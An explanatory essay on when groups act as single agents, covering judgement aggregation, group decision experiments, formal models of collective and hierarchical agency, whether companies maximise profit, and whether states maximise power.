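Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant wins if the court votes on liability, but loses if it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from the results. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

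List and Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers any procedure that works for every combination of consistent individual views, treats all members alike and applies the same rule to every proposition. No such procedure always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgements that includes its own logical consequences.

The three judges show why. Two accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both". If two votes are enough, the court accepts all three statements, which can't all be true. If two votes aren't enough, the court can't accept "not both". Since it must accept one or the other, it has to accept "both", which has only one vote. But then it accepts "P and Q" without accepting P, which has only two votes.

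A court could avoid the contradiction by requiring a majority of more than two-thirds. Fewer than a third of the judges would then reject any statement the court accepted, so if the court accepted all three statements, at least one judge would have to accept all three, which no consistent judge can do. But the court would sometimes have no opinion, and in this case it would have none on P, Q or liability.

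*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that the problem also disappears if members can line up so that, on every issue, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose own views are consistent. The three judges can't line up this way, but they could if the second judge rejected both premises. Groups whose members differ mainly along one dimension, such as left and right, are therefore less likely to contradict themselves.

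### Keeping to earlier decisions

List and Pettit also describe how a group can be consistent in practice, by letting some of its judgements override a majority. For example, three employees who own their company might be deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They have agreed to give it up if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss.

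| | Serious danger | Effective guard | Bearable loss | Give up the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the owners vote on the three premises and accept the conclusion that follows, the company will buy the guard even though every one of them opposes it. Someone who asked each owner about the pay rise would predict the wrong decision. To predict it correctly, an observer would have to know how the company makes decisions as well as what its members think.

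The same problem arises when a group makes its decisions at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Suppose the party will not borrow, so it can keep both promises only by making cuts. Suppose also that it has three equally large wings. One wants all three policies, another wants only lower taxes, and the third wants only more defence spending. Two-thirds of the party then supports each promise, and two-thirds opposes the cuts.

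A party that keeps to its earlier votes will make the cuts. If it had voted on cuts first, it would have ruled them out and then had to give up one of the promises. The same members can therefore end up with any of three consistent programmes, depending on which issue they vote on last.

A group can revise its earlier decisions, and may prefer to drop a promise when it sees what the promise implies. It needs somebody who notices conflicts between its judgements and a way of resolving them that members accept. In their later book *Group Agency* (2011), the same two philosophers argue that a group that manages this can be an agent in its own right. They call it autonomous to the extent that its attitudes cannot easily be reduced to features of its members.

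A group can make consistent judgements without having goals. The employees' company has the goal of preventing electrocution if it would look for another safeguard when the guard turned out not to work. If it would just file the invoice and forget about the danger, it has only followed a procedure.

### Is there anyone there besides the members?

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that corporations have intentions of their own because they have an organisation chart and rules that determine which decisions count as the corporation's. Suppose three directors vote for a new factory. One wants a bonus, one owes the chairman a favour, and one wants a job for his nephew. The reason stated in the approved plan is expansion in Asia. On French's account, that can be the company's reason even if no director cares about Asia.

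The plan may be a pretext. One test is what the company does if Asian demand collapses. If its procedures lead it to cancel the factory, the official reason helps to predict its behaviour. If the directors find a new justification for the same factory, their private reasons predict its behaviour better.

Alexander Wendt, a scholar of international relations, has argued that states are people. He objects that if "France wants" were only a convenient fiction, as many of his colleagues hold, it would not predict behaviour so well. He considers separately whether states have intentions, whether they are like organisms and whether they are conscious. Only the first question matters for whether a state is a goal-directed agent, so someone can accept that France has intentions without accepting that it has feelings.

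Other writers hold that only individuals act. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig analyses "the committee sacked the treasurer" as a claim about what several people did and what each intended to contribute. On this view, a spokesman's signature on a treaty binds the state because other people have agreed to treat it as binding, so explaining it requires no agent beyond the individuals involved.

The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling made a similar point about companies in 1976. They described the firm as a legal fiction that connects a set of contracts between individuals, such as workers, lenders and shareholders. What the firm does results from these people pursuing their own aims, much as the price of wheat results from many separate sales. In their view, a firm no more has goals of its own than the wheat market does.

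A company could have goals even if these critics are right that it contains nothing except people, contracts and equipment. A person contains nothing except cells, and her goals still help us predict what she does. By the behavioural definition of a goal-directed agent, what matters is whether supposing that a group has a goal improves predictions. Ludwig can accept that it sometimes does and still deny that groups are agents in his sense. The comparison with markets is a stronger objection, because it suggests that we may be able to explain orderly group behaviour without a group goal. Conflicts between managers and owners, or between ministries, are reasons to take that possibility seriously.

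### Are groups more rational or just more selfish?

Economists and psychologists have tested how groups behave by giving the same decision to individuals and to small groups, often of three people, who discuss it and agree on one answer. Two 2012 reviews, one by Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter and the other by Tamar Kugler, Edgar Kausel and Martin Kocher, both found that groups generally come closer than individuals to the behaviour that game theory predicts for rational, self-interested players. Groups tend to make fewer reasoning errors and, in many games, to give less away.

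The trust game illustrates the second tendency. A sender has £10 and can pass any amount of it to a receiver. The experimenter triples whatever she passes, and the receiver decides how much to give back. If she passes all of it and he returns half, each ends up with £15. But a receiver who cares only about money will return nothing, so a sender who expects this should keep her £10. Groups in the sender's position tend to pass on less than individuals do.

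Sending less is not necessarily more rational, because a sender who likes to be generous, or reasonably expects the receiver to share, can be consistent in sending more. Experiments of this kind mix two possible explanations, since a group may come closer to the prediction by reasoning better or by caring less about the other side. Members may find it easier to be greedy when they can think of it as loyalty to their teammates.

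A group can also reason better than its members without having a mind of its own. Suppose three people each have an independent 40% chance of solving a puzzle, and anyone who solves it can show the others why the answer is right. The group fails only if all three fail, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. If they had to vote without talking and needed two correct votes, their chance would be about 35%, which is worse than one person's. Whether groups are more rational than individuals therefore depends partly on the task and on how the group decides.

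Most groups in these experiments are strangers who meet for an hour and share the winnings equally. A cabinet or company board has a history, rival factions and members who may profit from different decisions. The experiments show that people can pursue a shared payoff effectively when they already agree on it. They are less informative about the councillors, whose problem was that they wanted different things.

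### When does a group behave like one agent?

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, made the predictive test for groups precise. They start with a detailed model of the members and a simpler model in which the group is one agent. The simpler model is valid if it gives the right results both when nobody interferes and when somebody changes how the members behave. Members don't need to share a goal or even think about one another, so in principle a market might qualify as an agent.

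There is a proof that two parts of a system can jointly pursue a goal that neither has. Its example is a common design for AI systems that learn by trial and error. An "actor" chooses actions that a "critic" rates highly, and the critic aims only to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. Similarly, a chef might want only to cook the dish with the highest sales forecast, while the forecaster wants only to be accurate. Neither cares about sales, but together they will choose whatever sells best. If customers' tastes change, the forecast will change, and then the menu will too.

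The proof covers a single decision and assumes that each part responds perfectly to the other. Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, conversely, a group can't be an agent in any interesting sense if every member follows a policy that would stay the same whatever changed elsewhere in the system. For example, thermostats that don't adapt when someone rewires the heaters don't gain that ability by being grouped together. This result assumes that the simpler model keeps all the information the group acts on.

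To see how voting rules matter, they simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen's utility depends on her own country's pollution, q, and the world's total pollution, Q:

U = aq − bq² − dQ²

The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. The first term is the benefit from polluting production, and the other terms are costs. Jørgensen and colleagues changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might. They then tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. They compared the errors in these predictions with the errors from assuming that pollution would not change.

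| How each country decides | Error if countries are agents | Error if nothing changes | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens report how much they value each level, and the highest total wins | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| A random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first rule, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, also charges citizens for the costs that their reports impose on others, so they have no reason to exaggerate. It works well here because the sum of the citizens' utilities is a function of the same form as each citizen's own, and the country maximises that sum. With a random citizen in charge, the result depends on who is drawn, which no model of a country with stable aims could predict.

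The simulation is a proof of concept, and Jørgensen and colleagues chose simplicity over realism. They also had to train a neural network to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in each country's preferences. Still, the simulation shows that the same citizens can form something close to a single agent under one constitution but not under another.

### Agents made of agents

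A group may be predictable as a single agent and still be bad for its members. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) ask when every member gains by joining a group. They represent an agent by the probabilities of the outcomes it tends to bring about, and define its utility from an outcome as the logarithm of that outcome's probability. They combine agents by raising each agent's probabilities to a power that reflects its weight, multiplying the results for each outcome, and rescaling the products to add up to 1.

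For example, two friends might be planning a holiday. The last column gives them equal weight.

| Destination | First friend | Second friend | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | 70% | 70% | 95.3% |
| Mountains | 29.9% | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| City | 0.1% | 29.9% | 2.4% |

Each friend's average utility rises from −0.62 to −0.53 because the combination almost rules out any destination that either of them dislikes. Lee and colleagues prove that such gains are possible for any number of agents if there are at least three outcomes.

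Two agents who assign different probabilities can't both gain when there are only two outcomes. The combined probability of the first outcome lies between theirs, so it is lower than one agent's and higher than the other's. The agent who gave that outcome the higher probability gains only if hers was below 50%, and the other gains only if his was above 50%. These conditions can't both hold, because her probability is higher than his.

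Some agents are incompatible no matter how they are weighted. Joining a group can also benefit an agent but harm one of its parts, as when a merger helps a department but harms one of its teams. If the members average their probabilities, which is like letting a random member decide, they can never all gain.

These proofs are about a particular model, whose logarithmic utility comes from the way developers train neural networks. That utility is a strange measure of what people or countries get from cooperating. Each friend could have raised her average utility to −0.36 on her own by always going to the sea, so some of their gain comes from being more decisive, which doesn't require a partner.

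No accepted general theory describes how an agent relates to the agents it is made of. In *Hierarchical Agency*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that such a theory should describe companies and employees with the same kind of mathematical object and represent the goals of both. He says it should also describe conflicts between levels, such as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal, or when a group becomes more of an agent by making its members less so. He hopes for a theory as useful as game theory but says that, as far as he knows, nobody has one yet.

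In a toy model from a reviewer of Kulveit's proposal, a choice counts as intended if some combination of beliefs and utilities makes it uniquely the best. Suppose two players can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin. Tossing can be the best choice for a player who expects her opponent to anticipate any definite choice. But no utility function for the pair makes it uniquely best for both to toss, because they could do at least as well by picking their favourite result directly. So their joint choice is not intended, even though each player's own choice is.

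Richard Ngo, who worked on the friends' model with Lee and Kondor, proposed a broader theory in 2025. He wants it to be "scale-free", meaning that the same principles apply to a mind, a company and a country. The standard way to merge two expected-utility maximisers is to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose two cafés share a bakery with a budget of £12, and each wants as many cakes as possible. A cake costs £1 for whichever café is nearer to that day's supplier and £2 for the other. Splitting the cakes equally would give each café four. Maximising the total gives all 12 to the nearer café, so if each is equally likely to be nearer, each can expect six on average. Ngo thinks merging agents this way is too fragile.

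Both cafés should welcome this arrangement before they know where the supplier is. Once they know, the one that gets nothing has a reason to leave, and each has a reason to lie about its costs. Critics replied that a merger which doesn't maximise some weighted sum generally misses gains that both sides could share. Ngo answered that people often refuse to hand all their power to someone who promises to take their interests into account. They would rather keep some power, even if that makes decisions inconsistent, and he sees democratic competition as an example.

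Ngo therefore suggests that the parts of an agent might settle their disagreements through something like prediction markets, auctions and votes in which a random member's choice can win. This seems at odds with the evidence that random dictatorship makes a group unpredictable and can't benefit everyone. Ngo would presumably reply that the threat of a random draw encourages members to agree on a compromise beforehand. He has not proved that bargaining would lead to such a system, and calls the work vague and tentative.

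Ngo also suggests that groups merge more easily when their goals are simple enough for others to understand. Two companies that both exist to make money for shareholders can agree on a price. Royal marriages could join kingdoms, as in Spain, because the negotiators treated a country's interests as those of its ruling family. The new kingdom might then have had a clear goal, but most of its inhabitants had not chosen it.

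## Do companies maximise profit or growth?

Even a single company's shareholders need a reason to agree on making money, because they may include pensioners who want income now, parents saving for a distant future and gamblers hoping for a quick gain.

The standard explanation, from the economist Irving Fisher, is that owners can use financial markets to get their money when they want it. Suppose Ruth and Sam each own half of a company with £1 million in spare cash. The company can pay out the cash today or buy a machine that will bring in £1.2 million in a year. Ruth wants to spend now and Sam wants to save. At an interest rate of 10%, £1.2 million in a year is worth £1.2 million / 1.1 = £1.09 million today. Ruth should vote for the machine and sell her half of the company for about £545,000, which is more than the £500,000 she would get from the payout. Sam will have £600,000 in a year,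 compared with £550,000 if he had saved the payout.

Maximising profit here means maximising the present value of all future profits, so a company may accept losses now for larger gains later. The argument depends on three assumptions: Ruth can sell at a fair price, she and Sam agree about what the machine will earn, and they care about the company only as a source of money. If Sam lives next to the factory and the machine is noisy, he may vote against it.

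Company law doesn't strictly require companies to maximise profit. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, but judges rarely overrule a decision that directors made honestly, carefully and without a conflict of interest. British law tells directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, while considering employees, the environment and other interests. In a 1919 Michigan case, Henry Ford wanted to stop paying special dividends and spend the money on expansion. The court made his company pay a dividend of about $19 million but let the expansion go ahead.

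### Managers who prefer size or comfort

The people who run a large company usually own little of it. Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers tend to want their company to be bigger than is good for shareholders, because size brings them pay, status and promotions. He thought the temptation was strongest when a company had cash left over after funding every project worth more than it cost. His main example was the American oil industry, where companies kept drilling and bought unrelated businesses when their shareholders would have done better with the cash.

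Growing a little beyond the most profitable size reduces profit only slightly. Suppose a company with £K million of capital earns £2√K million a year, and investors require 10% a year on that capital. The profit left after paying them, in millions of pounds, is 2√K − 0.1K, which is highest when K is 100. The table compares a manager who wants the most profit with one who wants the largest company that still makes £7.5 million after tax, enough to keep shareholders from sacking him.

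| Manager's aim | Capital without a tax | Profit without a tax | Capital with a 20% profits tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most profit | £100 million | £10 million | £100 million |
| Greatest size | £225 million | £7.5 million | £156 million |

The empire-builder more than doubles the company's size by giving up a quarter of its profit. The tax gives the profit-maximiser no reason to change anything, but the empire-builder has to shrink the company to raise its pre-tax profit to £9.4 million, which leaves £7.5 million after tax. Responses to real profits taxes are harder to interpret, because these taxes often fall on part of the return that investors require, which gives both managers a reason to invest less.

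Other managers may just want to avoid trouble. In the 1980s, many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Each state's law protected companies incorporated there, wherever their factories were, so Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan could compare neighbouring factories with protected and unprotected owners. In 2003, they reported that protected companies paid higher wages and closed fewer old factories, but also opened fewer new ones. Their productivity and profitability fell. Empire-builders who no longer feared a takeover should have built more, so these managers seem to have wanted what the economists called a quiet life.

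### Good enough

Herbert Simon doubted that managers could maximise anything as complicated as lifetime profit. He described them as satisficers, who search only until they find an option that is good enough. Their standard rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are not.

Stopping a search early doesn't prove that someone is a satisficer, because searching costs money. Suppose a company is looking for a warehouse, and each one it views is equally likely to be worth anything from nothing to £1 million. If each viewing costs £20,000, a company that maximises its expected gain should take the first warehouse worth at least £800,000. If each viewing costs £80,000, it should accept the first worth at least £600,000. A satisficer's standard may stay the same when the cost of viewing changes, and may drop after a bad year even if the cost hasn't changed.

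Richard Cyert and James March developed Simon's idea in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a company as a coalition whose members bargain over its goals. The sales department wants plenty of stock, for example, while the finance department wants less money tied up in it. They may never agree on how to rank these aims, but the company can still function by dealing with one target at a time and looking for a remedy only when it misses one. In good years it builds up slack, such as generous budgets and spare staff, which keeps every department content and gives the company something to cut in bad years.

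Cyert and March also studied how a department store set its prices. A few simple rules, such as adding a fixed percentage to the cost and rounding to a customary figure, predicted the great majority of the prices to the penny. The store seems to have followed fixed rules, much as a thermostat does. A better test of whether companies pursue profit is whether they abandon a routine that reduces it.

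### Advice that Indian mills had not bought

In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) tested whether firms were missing profits they could have made. They offered free consulting to randomly chosen plants owned by large Indian textile firms and compared them with a control group. The treated plants received five months of advice on matters such as quality control, stock and managing staff. The consultants also diagnosed problems at the control plants, but did not stay to help solve them.

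The advice raised productivity by 17% in the first year. According to Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of business policy, the treated plants cut quality defects by about a third and inventory by about a sixth, and annual profits rose by about $325,000. The consultants charged the project $75,000 for each treated plant, half their normal rate. Even at the normal rate, the advice would have paid for itself within a year. Within three years, the treated firms had also opened more plants.

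A defender of profit maximisation could reply that the owners had good reasons not to adopt these practices earlier. New routines take up an owner's time, and delegating work to managers gives them more chances to steal. The consultants did some of this work for free. But the gain was so large that these reasons are unlikely to explain everything, and Bloom and colleagues thought that lack of information was the main reason. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary from a network of researchers who run randomised trials, calls the evidence for this speculative. It reports that firms often hadn't heard of practices such as daily factory meetings. They knew about simpler ones, such as recording defects, but apparently didn't expect them to raise profits.

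A firm can want as much profit as possible and not know how to get it. But ignorance may not fully explain the mills' behaviour, because those that received only the diagnosis typically didn't adopt the more complex practices. They seem to have needed help with the work as well as information. Either way, anyone who assumed the mills were already making the most of their machines would have overestimated their output.

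### One price for every shop

Large American retailers employ specialists and have detailed sales records, so ignorance is a less likely explanation when they miss out on profit. In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019), DellaVigna and Gentzkow found that most food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their shops, even though customers in some places are much more sensitive to price than in others. They estimated that the median chain gives up $16 million of profit a year by not varying its prices between shops. An NBER summary of an earlier version, *The Effects of Uniform Pricing by US Retail Chains*, put the loss at 7% to 9% of profits.

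A small example shows why a chain might tolerate this. Suppose it buys an item for £20 and sells it in two shops. At a price of £p, the first shop sells 100 − p units and the second sells 80 − p. With separate prices, the chain should charge £60 in the first shop and £50 in the second, making a profit of £1,600 + £900 = £2,500. With a single price, it should charge £55 in both and make £2,450. If working out and maintaining separate prices costs more than £50, the single price is more profitable.

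The same reply could apply to real chains, but the hidden cost would have to be at least $16 million a year for the median chain. In the 2017 version of their paper, Della Vigna and Gentzkow consider several possible sources of this cost. A chain may want to advertise one price everywhere, avoid angering customers who find the same item cheaper in the next town, or avoid local price wars with its rivals. They found the most support for fixed costs of management, such as the effort of setting up a new pricing system. In the published paper, they emphasise managers' inertia and concern for the brand's image.

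Inertia can be consistent with profit maximisation or contradict it, depending on its cause. If changing the pricing system would cost more than it gained, keeping the old one maximises profit. If managers prefer to avoid the effort, they are putting their own comfort ahead of shareholders' profits. The loss is an estimate from a model of demand, and it fits both explanations. If better software made local pricing almost free, a profit-maximising chain should switch, but one whose managers prefer to avoid the effort might not.

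### When to kick the ball

A professional American football team has a clearer aim than a supermarket, because it is hard to see how most decisions during a game could affect its profits except through the chance of winning. *Do Firms Maximize?* (Romer, 2005) therefore used the National Football League to test whether firms maximise. A team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. On the fourth, it usually kicks, either for three points or to send the ball far from its own goal line. It can instead "go for it" by trying to gain the remaining yards, but if it fails, the other team gets the ball where the play ended.

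Romer used 732 games from the 1998, 1999 and 2000 seasons. He studied only the first quarter of each, when a team doesn't yet have to adjust its play to the score or the clock. He worked out the value of having the ball at each point on the field from a rule that links every situation to the one after it:

Value now = average of (net points scored before the next situation ± value of the next situation)

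The sign is plus if the same team has the ball next, and minus if the other team does. Because teams rarely went for it on fourth down, he estimated their chances from what happened on third down.

Suppose a team is two yards from the opponent's goal line on fourth down. A kick is almost certain to score three points. Trying for a touchdown has about a three-sevenths chance of scoring seven, which is also three points on average. But if the attempt fails, the opponents start from their own two-yard line, which is a very poor position. Trying for the touchdown is the better choice as long as its chance of success is at least about 18%, and it raises the chance of winning by about three percentage points. Teams faced this decision nine times in Romer's sample and kicked every time.

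Across the whole field, teams kicked on 959 of the 1,068 fourth downs where going for it was better on average. When kicking was better, they almost always kicked. Romer estimated that bolder choices throughout the game would bring a team slightly more than one extra win every three seasons. Coaches were under plenty of pressure to find even this modest gain, since they earned about $3 million a year on average and more than a fifth of teams changed their coach each year.

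Romer tested several hidden reasons for kicking:

- **Safe points.** A team might prefer a certain three points to a gamble on seven. But he estimated that seven points early in a game raise the chance of winning 2.4 times as much as three do, so the gamble is slightly better than it looks.
- **Private knowledge.** Coaches might know when an attempt is likely to fail. If so, the attempts they do make should succeed unusually often, and they don't.
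- **Momentum.** A failed attempt might demoralise the team. After 636 very bad plays of various kinds, teams did no worse than usual.

Aaron Schatz, who ran a football statistics website, told Scientific American that defences would play differently against a team that often went for it on fourth down. Romer had also considered this, and replied that attacking teams would adapt too and that both sides want nearly the same things on third down as on fourth.

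The remaining explanations are that somebody involved cares about something besides winning, or that coaches want to win but misjudge the odds. Fans or owners might hate to see a gamble fail. A team with one yard to gain near the opponent's 40-yard line has about a 51% chance of winning if it kicks. If it tries for the yard instead, it has a 64% chance of succeeding, which raises its chance of winning to 57%, and a 36% chance of failing, which lowers it to 47%. Trying therefore gives it about a 53% chance of winning overall. To be indifferent between kicking and trying, a coach would have to weigh a fall in the chance of winning about three times as heavily as an equal rise.

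Coaches also have careers to protect. Notre Dame Magazine's *Far Afield* quotes the writer Michael Lewis, who said that breaking with convention may be excellent strategy but is "a risky career move". A coach may be blamed for losing after a gamble, but less so for losing after a kick, because everyone kicks. If he kicks to protect his job, he may be maximising successfully for himself rather than the team.

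Romer suggested a way to separate bad judgement from unusual preferences. Better data and analysis should make coaches bolder if they misjudge the odds, but not if they or the fans dislike gambles. The frequency of attempts was roughly steady between 2002 and 2006, and *What was lost?*, a later study of fourth downs, reports no known evidence that coaches changed their decisions after Romer published his article. Teams have since become much bolder, especially from the late 2010s, as they hired more analysts. The change took more than a decade, even though teams can watch each other's decisions. It favours the bad-judgement explanation, although boldness may also have become safer for a coach's career once other coaches were doing it.

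### What companies do with their cash

The three tests are about missed profit, but a company could also fail to maximise profit by growing too much. A company that wanted to accumulate without limit would try to keep its earnings, and most large American companies don't. In the year to September 2025, members of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 of the largest, returned a record $1.685 trillion to shareholders, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P 500 Q3 2025 Buybacks Post Modest 6.2% Gain to $249.0 Billion*. They paid $664.9 billion of this as dividends and spent the rest buying back their own shares. Dividends per share for the index rose in 2025 for the 16th year in a row (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2026).

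Buybacks kept growing in 2026. They reached $825.4 billion in the first three quarters, 15% more than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm Birinyi Associates in 金融界's *AI投资热潮未阻美股回购步伐* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Banks and energy companies bought back more stock, while some technology companies bought back less because they were spending so much on data centres for AI.

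In *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, Murugaboopathy (2026) added up the figures for five of these companies: Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. The table gives their combined totals in billions of dollars. The first two figures for 2025 are approximate, because they come from the reported changes.

| January to September | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
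| Cash from operations | about 421 | 542.9 |
| Capital spending | about 277 | 556.9 |
| Dividends | 33.9 | 37.0 |
| Buybacks | 81.8 | 13.6 |
| Share of operating cash paid to shareholders | 27.4% | 9.3% |

In 2026 the five companies invested more than their businesses brought in, for the first time in data going back to 2011. Alphabet and Meta bought back no shares, after buying back $66.5 billion worth in the first nine months of 2025. In the third quarter, Amazon spent $75.9 billion on capital projects, earned $42.4 billion in cash from its operations and raised $48.1 billion in long-term debt.

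This looks more like accumulation, but profit maximisers would do the same if they thought AI would be profitable. Alphabet and Meta could have spent their spare cash on expansion in 2025, but they gave much of it to shareholders. They cut their buybacks when they thought they had a better use for the money. Jensen worried most about spare cash that managers could spend without asking anyone, whereas Amazon and Alphabet have had to persuade outsiders to lend to them or buy their shares.

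Even so, an empire-builder would welcome a plausible reason to double a company's investment. Lenders mainly care about being repaid, so their support doesn't show that the projects are good for shareholders. The founders of Alphabet and Meta also hold shares with extra votes, so other shareholders can't easily stop them. The companies may also be spending because they fear falling behind each other. The motives would be easier to tell apart if AI earned less than expected. A company pursuing profit should then cut its spending and return the cash to shareholders, whereas an empire-builder would look for other projects to spend it on.

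The way the companies cut their payouts fits Cyert and March's account better than Fisher's. Dividends and buybacks both give cash to shareholders, yet buybacks fell by 83% while dividends rose by 9%. Investors treat dividends as a commitment, so the companies treated buybacks as slack and cut them first.

### How long companies last

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) found that a publicly traded North American company's chance of disappearing was almost the same at every age. If companies turned profits into ever greater power, older ones should be less likely to disappear. The study covered more than 25,000 companies whose shares traded publicly between 1950 and 2009, and measured each company's lifespan from when it first reported sales in a large financial database to when it stopped. About half disappeared within roughly ten years.

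A half-life of ten years means that a company has about a 7% chance of disappearing in any year. Of 1,000 companies, about 125 would be left after 30 years and 31 after 50. The estimated half-life is about seven years if researchers leave out companies that still existed in 2009, and 10.5 to 12 years if they include them. Companies disappeared slightly less often in their first few years, perhaps because they had just raised money by selling shares. Companies that started out larger also tended to last longer.

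Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1% of these deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8%. Suppose a company's shares trade at £10 and a rival offers £13. Directors who cared most about the company's survival would refuse, but owners who want money will usually accept. The short lives of public companies are therefore evidence against the idea that companies seek their own survival above all else, and compatible with the idea that they serve their owners' wish for profit. The buyers get bigger, but they face much the same risk of disappearing later.

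### What the profit assumption predicts

Someone who assumes that companies maximise profit can usually predict the direction of their responses. Companies charge more when their costs rise, and invest more when they expect better returns. DellaVigna and Gentzkow found that differences in average prices between chains were broadly in line with what would be most profitable, although prices within each chain were not. But predicting the direction correctly is weak evidence that companies maximise profit, because a shop that applies a fixed mark-up would also charge more when its costs rise.

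The size of a response is harder to predict. In the example of the two shops, suppose a local factory closes and the second shop sells 20 fewer units at every price. If the chain sets separate prices, it should cut the price there by £10. If it sets one price for both shops, it should cut that price by £5. With 100 otherwise similar shops and one price, the best cut would be 10p. An economist who knew the chain's customers perfectly but not its pricing policy could therefore be wrong by a factor of 100 about the price cut in that town. We should expect the assumption to predict better when a decision matters more to the whole company, because the gain from getting it right is then more likely to exceed the cost of changing a routine.

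Long-run plans are the hardest to predict, because they depend on what managers believe about the future. Borrowing to build data centres maximises expected profit if Amazon's managers expect enormous demand for AI, but wastes money if they expect little. Almost any level of investment would maximise profit under some forecast, just as some utility function fits whatever a rock does. To test whether a company is maximising profit, an observer would have to find out what its managers expected when they approved the spending, then see whether they changed their plans when the results came in, which could take a long time, judging by the football coaches.

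## Do states maximise power?

Observers can compare a company's published profits with its plans, but no government publishes a figure for its power, which depends on soldiers, money, allies and geography. Scholars of international relations still make firm predictions about how much power states will seek.

In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer predicts that great powers will seek as much power as they can get. No higher authority protects them from attack, each has weapons that could harm the others, and no government can be certain what another intends. A great power that wants to survive should therefore become as strong as possible relative to its rivals, and ideally dominate its region. Mearsheimer calls this theory offensive realism. It resembles instrumental convergence, since governments with very different ideologies would all want power as a means to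 survival. Under the theory, a great power may still pass up a conquest that would leave it weaker.

Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) founded the school Mearsheimer belongs to, thought states want security more than power. A state that becomes too strong frightens others into arming and allying against it. Suppose three neighbouring states have 40, 30 and 30 units of military strength. If the strongest grows to 45 by taking five units from one neighbour, the other two can combine their 55 units against it. At 55 it would be stronger than both together, but Waltz would expect them to unite before then, so the strongest state may be safer staying at 40. Mearsheimer thinks threatened states often leave the fighting to each other, which gives an ambitious state a chance to expand.

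Other scholars explain foreign policy through factions, government departments and leaders. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Jack Snyder argued that interest groups can trade support until their country is expanding more than any of them wanted. In Germany before the First World War, the navy and heavy industry wanted a battle fleet, which antagonised Britain, while landowners wanted grain tariffs, which antagonised Russia. Each side backed the other's policy in return for support for its own, so Germany could antagonise both countries even though nobody had decided that it should.

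When a state's main rival collapses, Mearsheimer would expect the state to expand and Waltz would expect it to relax, whereas Snyder would ask who stood to lose from a smaller army. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the United States cut its military spending as a share of output, but also brought former Soviet allies into NATO. This mixed response did not rule out any of the three theories.

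### One blockade, three explanations

In October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) explains the blockade in three ways.

One explanation of the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 treats the United States as a single rational actor. Doing nothing would have left the Soviet missiles in place, and an air strike would have killed Russians and might have started a war. A blockade showed determination, used the navy where it was strongest, and left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

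Another explanation of the Cuban missile crisis starts from the routines of large organisations, which limited the president to options they were ready to carry out. Kennedy was interested in a small strike on the missiles alone, but the air force had prepared a much bigger attack and would not promise to destroy every missile.

Allison's remaining explanation is bargaining between officials. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, at first doubted that the missiles changed the military balance much. But Kennedy had publicly warned against them, and congressional elections were three weeks away, so he had to avoid looking weak. The military chiefs pressed for an air strike, but the blockade won because McNamara, the president's brother Robert and other trusted advisers came to support it.

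These explanations can all be partly true, because organisations may supply the options that politicians choose from. But the explanations lead us to expect different behaviour. The Soviet Union shipped the missiles in secret, but its crews built the sites in their standard layout with little camouflage, which helped the Americans identify them. Construction teams following their usual routine would be more likely to make this mistake than a single planner trying to keep the missiles secret.

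Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that Allison had overstated the bureaucracy's importance, because presidents choose their senior officials and can overrule them. One could test this by looking at what a state does when its officials change but the outside threat does not. Allison's more detailed explanations require minutes and memoirs that may take decades to appear, so a rival government trying to predict Kennedy's next move had little choice but to treat the United States as one actor, whether or not Wendt is right that states are people.

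### Is weakness fatal?

Mearsheimer's argument depends on weakness being dangerous. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, defines a state's death as the formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. A state can therefore die peacefully, as East Germany did in 1990, or without its borders changing. Fazal counts some occupations as violent deaths, including those that followed the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq.

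Between 1816 and 1945, when there were about a third as many states as now, one died every three years on average. If there were about 65 states, each had a roughly 0.5% chance of dying in a given year, compared with about 7% for the public companies in the previous section. The danger was still serious over a long period, since about a quarter of all states died violently in those years.

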